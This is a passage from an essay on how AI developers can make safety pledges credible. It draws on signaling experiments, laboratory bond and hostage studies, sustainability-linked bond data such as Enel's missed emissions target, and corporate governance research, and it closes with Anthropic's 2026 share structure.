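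A conditional pledge reduces the temptation to break it, which a signal of good character cannot do. Suppose pausing costs the careful developer 80 if its rival carries on but only 30 if the rival pauses too. With an even chance of enforcement, the developer needs a bond of 160 to keep a pledge made alone, but only 60 if the rival is also bound. A third developer that refused to pledge could raise the temptation again, and it would face no penalty if sanctions applied only to broken pledges.

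## Experiments: which costly signals people send and believe

The models assume that people send a costly signal when doing so benefits them, and that observers draw the right conclusion from it. Experimenters have tested both assumptions.

### How observers judge the four kinds of cost

Quek tested how believable each kind of cost makes a threat. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read about a country that threatens war unless a rival withdraws from disputed territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". They then rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The table shows the average ratings.

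| | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunk cost** | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| **Tied hands** | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| **Installment cost** | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| **Reducible cost** | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Quek concludes that every kind of cost can make a threat more credible if it is high enough, but the evidence for installment costs is weak. Threats with high installment costs were rated 4.35, which was not significantly different from the 4.00 for a costless threat and only marginally higher than the rating for low installment costs. Quek suggests that observers discount costs the sender has yet to pay. If so, a five-year contract with safety auditors might impress outsiders less than the same sum paid today.

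Low costs raised ratings only when they were reducible. In the other three rows, a cost of 2 produced slightly lower ratings than no cost, though these differences could easily be due to chance. Participants knew that the country could have paid much more, so they may have taken a low cost as a sign of weak resolve. A rich developer with a small safety budget could give the same impression.

The advantage of reducible costs is less clear than it looks. No threat in the first column carries a cost, yet the ratings there range from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap is wider than any effect of cost in the first three rows, so the wording of the scenarios evidently mattered a great deal. A threat with a low reducible cost scored 4.04, less than a tied-hands threat with no cost. At the highest cost, reducible-cost and tied-hands threats had almost equal ratings.

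All the scenarios concerned threats, and observers may judge promises of restraint differently. Quek cites 2018 research by Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon, who used fictional scenarios and found that sunk costs and tied hands can both make a threat more credible. Their very senior participants responded much as a national sample did, so surveys of the public may be a reasonable guide to how decision-makers judge these signals.

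### When receivers ignore an honest signal

People who rate an imaginary country lose nothing by being wrong, but participants in Quek's experiments, published in 2016, played a signaling game for money, either online or in a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Quek randomly assigned senders high or low resolve, and any sender could pay a sunk cost along with a threat. The game's only equilibrium was a separating one, so receivers should have been able to infer a sender's resolve from whether the sender paid.

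Senders with high resolve were more likely to pay, roughly as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, receivers were equally likely to back down whether or not the sender had paid. Threats sent without payment deterred 51 percent of receivers online and 56 percent in the laboratory.

Receivers failed to use the information in the payment, possibly in part because the payment was small. It was 2 on a scale of 10, the same level that failed to raise the ratings for sunk costs in the later survey. Imada (2023) similarly found that adding trivial compensation to an organization's apology made it no more effective than words alone. A developer could therefore send an honest but modest signal and gain no trust from it.

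How much people signal also depends on who else is in their group. *Introducing a Signaling Institution* (Bolle and Kaehler, 2007) found that a larger share of trustworthy people paid to show they were trustworthy when the group contained fewer of them. Trustworthy people who were unwilling to pay were trusted less once signaling was possible. If outside audits became a common way to show care, a careful developer that refused one might be mistaken for a careless one.

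### Choosing to pay and having to pay

People who send a costly signal may behave better afterward because the signal reflected a commitment they already had, or because bearing its cost made them more committed. Psychologists have proposed the second explanation for painful initiations, after which new members may value a group more because they suffered to join it.

*The role of costly commitment signals in assorting cooperators during intergroup conflict* (Lang, Chvaja and Purzycki, 2023) reports four studies that tested preregistered hypotheses to separate these explanations. The final samples totaled 1,363 American adults.

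Participants played in groups of four. Each had $2 and could put any part of it into a common pool, which the experimenters doubled and divided equally. A player who put in a dollar got only 50 cents of it back, so a selfish player would contribute nothing, although the group earned the most if everyone contributed everything. In an earlier game, about half the participants had matched what others gave. The experimenters classified them as cooperative and the rest as selfish.

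In the first three studies, participants chose between a group that required members to throw away some money to show that they intended to contribute a lot and a group that was free to join. The required amount was 5 cents for half the participants and 30 cents for the other half. From the second study on, groups also competed in pairs, and the group with the larger pool took a quarter of the other's pool.

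The fourth study repeated the second, but the experimenters assigned people to the groups at random. The table shows what share of their remaining money people contributed on average.

| | Participants | How they joined a group | Contribution in paying groups | Contribution in free groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Study 1** | 337 | By choice | 60% | 47% |
| **Study 2** | 317 | By choice | 68% | 50% |
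| **Study 3** | 328 | By choice | 67% | 47% |
| **Study 4** | 381 | By assignment | 58% | 55% |

When people choose their group, the paying groups can attract those who already intend to cooperate. Random assignment gives both kinds of group the same mix of people, so any remaining difference must come from the payment or from chance. The difference was 18 points in Study 2 but only 3 points in Study 4, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

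In Study 2, 44 percent of people who chose to pay were also willing to give up an extra dollar to damage the rival team, compared with 31 percent in the free groups. The gap was similar in Study 3 but absent in Study 4. Paying showed loyalty to one's own group, which is different from general goodwill. A developer's sacrifices might likewise show devotion to its own mission without showing that it would protect outsiders.

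Lang and colleagues conclude that signaling tracks cooperative intent but doesn't create it. The evidence for the first claim is stronger than the evidence for the second. The estimate in Study 4 is imprecise, and its margin of error includes an effect about four-fifths as large as the one in Study 2. Only 5 percent of those assigned to pay contributed nothing, compared with 11 percent of the others, although that difference could be due to chance.

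In the trust game described in *Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?*, people who made a promise were more trustworthy than those who didn't, even when the experimenters never delivered the message. But average trustworthiness did not fall when the experimenters allowed only messages without promises, so the people who made promises were probably more trustworthy to begin with.

### Safety spending under compulsion

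Suppose a law requires every developer to spend 60 on safety. Careful and careless developers both comply, like the people the experimenters assigned to pay, so the spending doesn't show which developers are careful. If only careful developers spent that much before, the law removes a signal that outsiders could rely on. Outsiders can still learn something from what a developer does beyond the legal minimum, provided a careless developer would find it too expensive to copy.

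Study 4 gives little reason to expect that forcing a careless developer to spend money on safety will make it care about safety. The extra safety work may still be worthwhile, as with a subsidy.

An investor's conditions are harder to interpret. Suppose a start-up accepts funding on the condition that it spends a tenth of the money on safety. The spending is compulsory once the start-up signs, but it chose to sign. If it turned down an equally large offer without the condition, that choice suggests a careful founder. If it had no other offer, the condition is mainly evidence of what the investor cares about.

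Compulsory safety spending could still change a company in ways that throwing away 30 cents can't change a person. A developer required to employ 50 safety researchers would have 50 people who might object if its leaders wanted to break a pledge. Whether they have any influence depends on how the company makes decisions, which the studies by Lang and colleagues could not test.

### Higher prices did not always reveal more

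In Study 1, the cheaper signal was more informative. When joining the paying group cost 5 cents, 45 percent of cooperative players and 20 percent of selfish players joined. When it cost 30 cents, 38 percent of cooperative players and 33 percent of selfish players did. If the two types are equally common, 69 percent of those who paid 5 cents were cooperative, compared with 54 percent of those who paid 30 cents. The cheaper signal also separated the two types better in Study 3.

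Study 2 is more ambiguous. People who paid the high price contributed 83 percent of what they had left, more than any other group. But only 29 of 156 participants chose to pay it, so the result may be largely due to chance.

Lang and colleagues suggest that some selfish players joined the expensive groups because they expected to find more generous people to exploit. These players would then resemble the careless developer that burns money because it can profit from abusing trust. In Study 3, however, neither selfish nor generous participants said they expected the paying group to have a bigger advantage at the high price than at the low one.

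An earlier experiment had the opposite result. In *Advertising cooperative phenotype through costly signals facilitates collective action*, Lang, Chvaja and colleagues (2022) offered 372 Czech students the same kind of choice, and 284 of them went on to play five rounds with the same partners. Joining the paying group again cost 2.5 or 15 percent of their money, this time in every round. At the high price, 57 percent of cooperative students and 32 percent of selfish ones chose the paying group, compared with 67 and 61 percent at the low price. The gap between cooperative and selfish students was wider at the high price, as the experimenters had predicted, but the estimate of this difference was too uncertain to be conclusive.

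The number of rounds may explain why the results conflict. A selfish player who has paid to join a group can exploit the others immediately, but in a longer game the others will respond by contributing less, while the player has to keep paying. The Czech paper predicted that selfish players would join expensive groups more often if they played only once. A developer's pledge to stop may also face only one serious test, which makes the American results the more worrying comparison.

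Both sets of experiments suggest that cheap signals can be more profitable than expensive ones. In simulations based on choices made in the American Study 1, members of the 5-cent group earned an average of $3.18, compared with $2.94 in the corresponding free group. Members of the 30-cent group earned $2.69, compared with $2.92 in their corresponding free group. Among the Czech students, members of the low-cost paying group earned the most. High prices also kept out many cooperative people, and even at 5 cents, more than half the cooperative players in Study 1 declined to pay. The absence of a costly signal is therefore only weak evidence that a developer is careless.

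### Bonds in the laboratory

In experiments with bonds, by contrast, a bond large enough to deter cheating worked whether or not people chose it. In *Efficiency in the trust game*, Bracht and Feltovich (2007) gave an investor 2 units of money to keep or invest. If invested, the money grew to 8 units and went to a second player, the allocator, who could share it equally or keep it all. Keeping it all earned the allocator 4 units more than sharing, so an investor who expected selfish behavior would not invest.

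In some versions, the allocator could first place money in escrow, which they would lose if they kept the proceeds. No one received the forfeited money, including the investor. In theory, an escrow of more than 4 makes sharing the better choice for the allocator, and a smaller one has no effect.

Large escrows worked much as the theory predicts. Most investors invested, most allocators shared, and allocators who could choose a large escrow nearly always did. The outcome was similar when the experimenters imposed the escrow. Without a large escrow, sharing and investment both declined over the experiment, and in some cases investment fell to zero.

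In the early rounds, investors were more willing to trust an allocator who had put a small amount in escrow if it was the largest amount available, as though doing everything possible showed good faith. The allocators' later behavior did not justify this trust, and investors eventually stopped making the distinction. Outsiders could make the same mistake with a developer that accepts the largest fine available under a weak law.

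Imposed penalties look less effective in experiments that ask people what they think of an organization. In *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events* (Nakayachi and Watabe, 2005), participants considered an organization that had caused a harmful incident more trustworthy if it volunteered to be monitored and to punish itself for further failures.

In related questionnaire experiments, 561 Japanese undergraduates rated a manager higher on integrity and competence when the manager volunteered for such a system. The improvement was almost as large as for a manager who ran the organization well without one. Ratings did not improve when someone else imposed the system.

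These results are compatible because the experiments measured different things. An imposed penalty gives no evidence of an organization's integrity, which is part of its type. The investors only had to decide whether sharing would be in the allocator's interest. A regulator that imposes a large enough fine on a developer could reasonably rely on the developer's pledge more than before without thinking better of the developer's leaders.

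### When people post hostages

Bracht and Feltovich's allocators risked nothing by posting a large bond if they intended to share. Posting one is harder when both sides are tempted to cheat. Werner Raub and Gideon Keren tested a model of hostages in several experiments and report in *Hostages as a Commitment Device* (1993) that the results support the model's main predictions. People responded to whether posting a hostage and then cooperating was an equilibrium, and to whether it was a maximin strategy, meaning the one with the least bad worst case.

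A later experiment, in which 216 participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma, suggests that people give a lot of weight to the worst case when deciding whether to post hostages. In this game, each player does better by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats. People were encouraged to post hostages only if doing so was part of an equilibrium, but that alone was not enough. When posting was also the safest choice, both players posted hostages and cooperated. Setup costs significantly discouraged people from using the arrangement, while hostages that brought in a bonus had no effect on cooperation.

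Developers may therefore refuse a bond when a mistaken ruling or a rival's bad faith could cause them a large loss, even if the bond would benefit them on average. A simple procedure with a trusted arbitrator might persuade more of them to take part than a subsidy would, although no one has tested this on companies.

Trust also depends on whether the victim of a breach receives the forfeited bond. Raub claims that this compensation has a strong effect, based partly on experiments that Chris Snijders published in 1996 and, with Vincent Buskens, in 2001. Bracht and Feltovich's results show that a large enough bond can work without compensation. Compensation should matter more when the bond is too small to deter every breach.

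A record of past behavior can build trust even without a bond. Feltovich let investors in a trust game see their partner's previous decision, receive a free message from the partner, or both. Seeing the decision substantially increased cooperation, while messages had little effect.

### From a $2 game to a company

The temptations in these experiments were small. In the first American study, a player who contributed nothing instead of $2 gained $1. Lang and colleagues note that behavior in small-stakes games tracks real behavior relatively well, but they expect people would signal more if they had more to lose from betrayal. According to Bracht and Feltovich, the usual results of the basic trust game hold even with stakes of two weeks' income. That result is reassuring about individuals, but a developer might gain billions by breaking a pledge.

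The experimenters also removed much of what makes a company hard to judge. Quek told participants exactly what the signal cost. Bracht and Feltovich took the escrow from every allocator who kept the proceeds, so no allocator could escape detection or negotiate a release the way a company might.

In these games, players threw away their own money and then decided themselves whether to cooperate. Company executives spend money that belongs largely to shareholders, so an expensive signal may cost them little personally, and they may have left by the time the company has to fulfill the pledge.

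The experiments also tested commitments over only a short time. The Czech students played the game about a week after choosing a group, and people in the American studies played right away. Even so, the Czech students' average contribution fell from 62 percent of their remaining money in the first round to 36 percent in the fifth. An AI developer may have to keep its pledge for years while the rewards for breaking it grow. Neither Lang and colleagues nor Bracht and Feltovich raised the temptation after people had committed, so their experiments cannot show how many would have kept their word under greater temptation.

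## Market data: green pledges with and without a financial penalty

The experiments put small sums at risk for short periods, whereas companies have borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars on terms linked to promises to pollute less. Some companies restrict how they may spend the money, which is a costly signal. Others agree to pay more interest if they miss a target, which is a penalty for breaking a pledge. Both groups issue bonds, which here means loans that investors can buy and sell, not the forfeits that the earlier models call bonds.

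### Green bonds and linked bonds

A company that issues a green bond promises to spend the money on environmental projects. *Corporate green bonds* (Flammer, 2021) gives the example of Unilever, which borrowed £250 million in 2014 to halve waste, water use and greenhouse gas emissions at its factories. The issuer gives up some freedom over how it spends the money and often pays an outside firm to certify the bond. But if it spends the money as promised and its total emissions still rise, it usually owes investors nothing extra.

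Misusing the money raised by a green bond can have consequences for the issuer. In 2017 a controversy arose over whether a €500 million bond from the Spanish oil company Repsol was really green. Repsol's shares fell by about 1 percent that day, and the main green bond indices later excluded the bond.

A company that issues a sustainability-linked bond, or linked bond, can spend the money on anything, but it has to pay a higher interest rate if it fails to meet a stated target by a stated date. This increase is called a step-up.

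Suppose a company borrows €500 million for ten years at 2 percent and promises to cut its emissions by 30 percent by the end of the sixth year. If it fails, the rate rises to 2.25 percent for the last four years, which adds €1.25 million a year in interest, or €5 million in all. If the cuts would cost €3 million, the penalty makes them worthwhile. If they would cost €20 million, the company saves money by missing the target unless the penalty is at least 1 percentage point.

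Of the two instruments, only the sustainability-linked bond is a binding commitment, because a green bond's costs do not depend on the company's later emissions.

### Green bonds as signals

Flammer tested the signaling explanation on green bonds that companies issued from 2013 to 2018. The sample included 384 days on which listed companies announced such bonds. From five trading days before an announcement to ten days after it, the company's shares gained an average of 0.49 percent more than expected from market movements. Share prices normally don't react significantly to ordinary bonds.

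The gain was 0.71 percent for certified bonds and 0.27 percent for uncertified ones. It was 0.80 percent for a company's first green bond and 0.25 percent for later ones. Signaling theory predicts both patterns, because certification makes the signal more expensive and investors learn less from a repeated one. However, both differences could be due to chance.

To study emissions, Flammer paired each green bond issuer with a company in the same country and industry that had issued only ordinary bonds and had similar finances and environmental ratings before the bond. From the second year after the bond, green issuers emitted about 13 tons less carbon dioxide per $1 million of assets than the comparison would predict, equal to about 13 percent of their earlier average of 101 tons. Companies with certified bonds accounted for nearly all of the reduction.

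The borrowed money probably explains little of this, since the average bond raised $0.26 billion for a company with $33.5 billion in assets. Cheap credit doesn't seem to have been the motive, because green bonds had almost the same yields as similar ordinary bonds from the same companies. Flammer concludes that green bonds signal a real commitment to the environment.

Heavy polluters must account for most of the average fall of 13 tons per $1 million of assets, because half of the issuers with emissions data started below 14 tons and could hardly have cut that much. The measure also divides emissions by assets, so a company could improve its figure by growing without polluting any less.

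Companies choose whether to issue green bonds, and companies matched by size and ratings may still have managers with different plans. The bonds can still be a signal, but the results give no reason to expect emissions to fall if a law forced every company to issue them. Compulsory payments made little difference to behavior in the experiments by Lang and colleagues.

Green bonds may also show only that a company will cut emissions when doing so is profitable, not that it would when doing so is expensive. They are most common in industries where environmental performance affects profits, and Flammer suggests that the early ones may have financed projects that were profitable anyway.

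### Are the step-ups large enough?

Critics of green bonds argue that companies have no direct financial incentive to behave well once they have issued them. *Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds* (Feldhutter, 2024) describes sustainability-linked bonds as a possible solution, but says they will not work as intended if companies choose easy targets or investors misprice the bonds.

Kölbel and Lambillon (2022), in *Who pays for sustainability?*, compared 145 sustainability-linked bonds with ordinary bonds from the same companies. Yields on the linked bonds were on average 0.09 percentage points lower, which saved the issuer an average of $7.1 million. An issuer that missed all its targets would pay an average of $4.1 million in extra interest. On these averages, a company that never intended to meet its targets would still save a net $3 million.

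Careless companies could therefore also gain from issuing linked bonds, so issuing one does not show that a company is careful. After the issue, the company keeps its $7.1 million whether or not it reaches the target, so its financial incentive to do so comes from the $4.1 million penalty.

The size of the saving is uncertain. The difference of 0.09 points could be due to chance. When Kölbel and Lambillon allowed for changes in interest rates and credit risk, it rose to about 0.22 points and became statistically significant. The saving exceeded the penalty for only 64 of the 145 bonds, so the average depends on large savings on a minority of them. Investors clearly accepted lower yields in 2021 but not in 2022. In *The design flaw in Sustainability-Linked Bonds*, Lefournier (2023) argues that a linked bond and an ordinary bond from the same borrower should have the same yield, and that in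 practice they do.

Kölbel and Lambillon found no sign that investors accepted lower yields in return for larger interest-rate step-ups. The yield discount was about 0.3 percentage points larger on a company's first sustainability-linked bond than on later ones. They infer that investors valued the public commitment more than the details of the contract.

### Late targets and early repayment

An issuer can also weaken the penalty through the other terms of the bond. Ul Haq and Doumbia's World Bank working paper *Structural Loopholes in Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (2022) examined 208 linked bonds issued by the end of 2021. Among those whose only penalty was a step-up, about 60 percent had a total step-up of exactly 0.25 percentage points, for no clear reason.

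A late target date reduces the penalty because the company pays the higher rate for less time. The cement company Holcim, for example, issued an €850 million bond that matures in 2031 and has a 2030 target. Its step-up is 0.75 points, three times the usual size, but Holcim would pay it for only about a year, at a cost of about €6.4 million.

On average, step-up bonds had target dates 57 percent of the way through their lives. The average was 36 percent where companies would instead earn a lower rate by reaching the target. This comparison is uneven, with 229 step-ups and only 19 rewards. But larger step-ups also had later target dates, by about 11 percent of the bond's life for each additional 0.25 points.

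A company can avoid the higher rate by repaying the bond early. About 65 percent of the linked bonds allowed this, compared with 23 percent of corporate green bonds and 12 percent of other corporate bonds. Most of these options would not help a company avoid a penalty, because it would have to compensate investors for the lost interest or could repay only in the last few months. That left 40 bonds, or 19 percent of the sample, with an option that could help. Of those with step-ups, fewer than half required an extra fee for repaying with the target unmet, and the fee averaged about 0.15 percent of the loan.

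The table applies these terms to the €500 million bond in the earlier example.

| Terms | Cost of missing the target |
|---|---|
| **Target date at the end of year 6** | €5 million |
| **Target date at the end of year 8** | €2.5 million |
| **Target date at the end of year 6, with early repayment straight afterward for a 0.15 percent fee** | €0.75 million |

A company that repays early must find the money or borrow again at current rates, so the real saving could be smaller. The bonds were also too new for Ul Haq and Doumbia to see whether issuers would use early repayment this way. They found that companies with high emissions tended to set later target dates. These companies may have wanted to limit the cost of missing a target, though they may also have needed more time to cut emissions.

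### Enel's missed target

The Italian energy company Enel is the largest issuer of sustainability-linked bonds. Its target for 2023 was to emit at most 148 grams of greenhouse gases per kilowatt-hour of electricity, down from 229 grams in 2022, according to Enel's *Sustainability-linked financing report*. TwentyFour Asset Management's *Small miss for Enel, big step for the sector* puts the actual figure at 160 grams, about 8 percent over the limit. Enel blamed the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when it generated more electricity from coal than expected.

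Missing the target raised Enel's interest rate by 0.25 percentage points on about $11 billion of bonds, or roughly $27 million a year. Bloomberg's *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds* (ESG stands for environmental, social and governance) puts the total extra interest at about €83 million. Enel had also linked loans to the target, including a €13.5 billion credit facility. The increase on that facility was only 0.05 percentage points, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), or €6.75 million a year if Enel borrowed the full amount.

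These sums are small for Enel. The company paid €5.3 billion in dividends in 2023 and ended the year with gross debt of €74.9 billion, according to its *Analysis of the Group's financial position and structure*. The €83 million is less than 2 percent of those dividends. Energy Connects' *Top Issuer in $250 Billion ESG Bond Market Risks Trigger Event* reports that before the miss, analysts at CreditSights expected a larger bill of €107 million and still thought it would "barely move the dial".

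The temptation to miss the target is harder to estimate, because outsiders don't know what reaching it would have cost Enel. But they can estimate the break-even cost. Suppose Enel generated 200 billion kilowatt-hours that year. Emitting 12 grams less per kilowatt-hour would have avoided 2.4 million tons of emissions, so the €83 million penalty works out to about €35 per ton. If the cuts would have cost more than that, the step-up was too small to make them worthwhile. They may well have cost more, because replacing coal power was unusually expensive during the energy crisis.

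The penalty in Enel's bonds was enforceable. The contracts specified a numerical target and a date, and Enel told investors that it would pay the higher interest rate. If the increase failed to change Enel's decision, the likely reason is that the extra interest was less than Enel stood to gain by missing the target.

The miss is weak evidence that Enel had stopped caring about its emissions. Enel had cut its emissions rate by 30 percent in a year and was aiming for 130 grams in 2024, below its earlier target of 140. However, GlobalCapital's *After its step-up, Enel should issue an SLB* points out that part of the cut came from selling Enel's Russian business, whose power plants may keep running and emitting under their new owner.

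When Enel missed its emissions target, the affected bonds outperformed by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points because prices had only partly reflected the extra interest, according to MNI's *Enel (Baa1/BBB)* (2024). Bondholders therefore had little financial reason to want Enel to reach its target, and the people harmed by the additional emissions received none of the penalty.

### Targets with no penalty attached

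Many climate targets have no financial contract behind them, so a company that misses one risks mainly its reputation. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Lu, Kim and Jiang, *Nature Climate Change*, 2025) looked at what happened to 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020.

| What became of the 2020 target | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **The company reached it** | 633 | 61% |
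| **The company missed it** | 88 | 8% |
| **The researchers could find no outcome** | 320 | 31% |

The airline Finnair did not mention its earlier target in its 2020 financial statements, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It had instead set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045.

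Companies that missed their targets seldom drew attention to it. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of these 88 companies, and only 26 companies acknowledged the failure in their reports. They found no press releases about the failures and media coverage of only three, all at companies that had acknowledged the failure in their own reports. They found no coverage of the targets that had disappeared.

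Share prices and trading volumes did not react significantly to the outcomes of companies' targets. Companies that missed their targets also did not suffer a significant loss in media sentiment or environmental ratings. New targets, however, received wide coverage, and rating agencies viewed them favorably. Companies could therefore gain from announcing a target and lose little by missing it, which makes such targets close to cheap talk.

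With only 88 known failures, the study could have missed a small market reaction. Investors may also have noticed the failures and thought they had little effect on profits. Many of the 61 percent that succeeded may have chosen targets they expected to reach anyway.

If missed targets could come to light only through media coverage, a company that missed its target would have had about a 3 percent chance of exposure. Under the bond condition, deterring the company would then have required damage to its reputation about 29 times as large as the temptation to miss the target.

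Enel's miss received much more attention. Enel is an unusually large issuer, but its bonds also gave investors a financial reason to follow its emissions, and analysts were estimating the penalty months before the deadline. A step-up may therefore influence a company partly by making failure more visible.

These studies do not show whether linked bonds make companies more likely to reach their targets. The companies that accept a step-up may be those most confident of success or most eager to borrow cheaply. A fair test would compare the later emissions of similar companies with and without a step-up, ideally where a company's own plans did not determine whether it had one.

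### A step-up for an AI developer

Emissions suit a contract with a financial penalty because a company can measure them every year and an auditor can check the result. Nobody can measure an AI developer's contribution to the risk of a catastrophe in the same way. Years without a disaster may mean that the developer was careful or lucky, or that the risk was low.

A lender could follow Schelling's advice and tie the interest rate to something observable, such as whether the developer completed a specified test. But the developer might then choose an easy test, just as a power company can reach its target by selling a plant. The developer also could not undo a catastrophe the way a company that misses an emissions target can make additional cuts the next year.

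The penalty would also have to be much larger than usual. Suppose a developer borrows $10 billion for five years and accepts a step-up of 0.25 percentage points if it breaks a pledge to pause. Breaking the pledge immediately would cost it $125 million in extra interest. To match $500 million in profit lost by pausing, the step-up would have to be 1 point. To match $5 billion, it would have to be 10 points, and the lender might worry that the developer could not pay. The penalty shrinks as the loan approaches maturity. With a step-up of 0.25 points, breaking the pledge at the start of the final year would cost only $25 million, even if the developer had more to gain from breaking it by then.

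## Leaders and company charters: whose disposition a pledge reveals

Enel's managers decided how much coal to burn, but its shareholders paid the extra interest. Similarly, one group of people may make an AI developer's safety pledge, another may pay for it, and a third may be in charge when it comes due. A company's type is a forecast of what particular people will decide, since the company has no mind of its own. To learn anything from a costly act, an outsider has to ask who paid for it, who could reverse it, and how long those people will stay.

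### Founders, directors, staff and the company

A founder who turns down a lucrative investment because of its terms gives up personal wealth, which is good evidence of what the founder cares about. The refusal is evidence about the company only while the founder can still make or block its decisions. A safety budget is weaker evidence of the founder's priorities, because a founder who owns 2 percent of the company bears only $2 million of the cost of a $100 million project.

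Directors usually pay nothing for the safety measures they approve, and the next board can cancel those measures. Directors reveal more about themselves when they take a personal risk, for example by opposing a popular chief executive who could have them replaced.

Employees can show concern by working for less than they could earn elsewhere, or by resigning in protest and forfeiting shares. A resignation is hard to fake, so it is good evidence of the employee's concern, but it also makes the company less careful. Suppose 100 of a developer's 500 employees would object to breaking a pledge. If 50 of them resign, the objectors' share of the staff falls from 20 percent to 11 percent.

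A contract in the company's name still binds the company after all these people have left. If the company breaches it in five years, it will owe the penalty no matter who is running it, and its shareholders at that time will bear the cost.

### Reputations that outlive people

A company's reputation can restrain leaders who will soon leave. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, treated the firm as the carrier of a reputation that its owners can sell.

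Suppose each owner runs a developer for one year and then sells it. In the earlier example, the extra income from being trusted was worth 200, so a buyer would pay that much for the developer's reputation. An owner who breaks a pledge gains 80 but loses the 200 from the sale. Even an owner who cares nothing about safety therefore keeps the pledge, because a breach would reduce the buyer's future income and so lower the sale price.

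The lasting element in this account is an incentive, so outsiders don't need to know anything about any owner's character. But the incentive works only if buyers can see whether the developer kept its word and the person who decides has a stake in the company's name. A chief executive with 1 percent of the shares would gain 0.8 on them from the breach and lose 2, which still favors keeping the pledge. A bonus of 3 for higher sales this year would reverse that, as would the chance to sell the shares before anyone discovered the breach.

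Kreps also considered situations that nobody foresaw when the company made its promises. Outsiders then need a simple principle for judging whether the company has kept faith, and Kreps saw corporate culture partly as a way of teaching that principle to newcomers. When the principle fits a situation badly, the company may follow it anyway, because outsiders might not be able to tell a sensible exception from a breach.

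Nobody owns the reputation of a group such as a profession or a company's staff, so nobody can sell it. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, Tirole (1996) assumed that outsiders see only part of each member's record and judge members partly by how the group has behaved. Newcomers therefore inherit the group's reputation.

Suppose a manager at a developer can gain 30 by cutting a corner on safety. At a trusted developer, a clean record is worth 50 to the manager's career, so the manager does the work properly. At a distrusted one, outsiders doubt even a clean record, so it is worth only 10 and the same manager cuts the corner. In both cases, the manager's choice reinforces the developer's reputation. Tirole showed that one episode of misconduct can keep a group in the bad outcome long after everyone responsible has left, and that a short campaign against misconduct may not be enough to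 get it out.

On this theory, outsiders need to know more than whether individuals are careful, because a careful person may behave differently in a company that nobody trusts. A careful new chief executive also cannot quickly restore trust in a developer whose earlier leaders broke their word.

### How much depends on the person at the top

Economists have tried to measure how far a company's conduct depends on who runs it. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed about 500 top managers who each worked for at least two large American companies between 1969 and 1999. If one company borrows more than usual under a certain manager, and a second company starts to do so after that manager joins, the manager is a likely cause.

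Bertrand and Schoar measured how much managers' identities explained beyond each company's permanent characteristics, its changing finances and the year. Managers made a difference to investment, borrowing, acquisitions and cost-cutting. Including their identities raised the explained share of the variation in return on assets, a measure of profitability, by about 5 percentage points.

Davidson, Dey and Smith (2019), in *CEO Materialism and Corporate Social Responsibility*, attributed 63 percent of the variation in companies' social-responsibility scores to individual chief executives. This figure is not comparable with Bertrand and Schoar's 5 points, because they counted only the variation that managers explained beyond what company characteristics could. Davidson, Dey and Smith also found lower scores at companies whose chief executives owned a lot of luxury goods.

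There is good reason to doubt that the leaders caused all of this. Boards choose chief executives, and a board that wants to cut costs will hire a cost-cutter. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, studied chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to the company's plans, such as death or illness. Company policies changed no more than usual afterward. Larger changes followed other departures, where the board may have wanted a new direction.

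Most chief executives also appear in the data for only a few years, so an estimate of one executive's effect includes the effects of other events in that time, such as a scandal or a merger. Across hundreds of executives, these coincidental effects can look like a lot of personal influence. Social-responsibility scores are also limited as evidence about pledges because they largely reflect a company's policies and disclosures. None of these studies observed leaders deciding whether to keep a promise that had become very expensive.

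If boards pick leaders for the policies they want, an outsider who reassesses a developer after it replaces its chief executive also needs to know who picks the board.

### Who holds the votes at Anthropic

Anthropic had to disclose this when it registered to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, describes five classes of shares, and *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, keeps the same structure. The shares began trading that month after a sale that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

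| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| **F** | A company formed by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| **T** | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
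| **E** | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| **N** | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' company, the Founder LLC, can outvote everyone else on general matters, and issuing more shares does not dilute its 50.1 percent of the vote. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders generally cannot affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote".

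The board is the exception. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of a Reuters report, describes a draft filing under which the Trust elects four of the seven directors. Holders of Class F and Class A shares elect the other three, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister, Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board.

Anthropic justifies the founders' power by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and warns investors that the structure may lead to decisions that hurt the share price. In the same draft, it points to sacrifices it has already made. It limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills, and chose not to develop image and video generators so it could use its computing power for research and safety.

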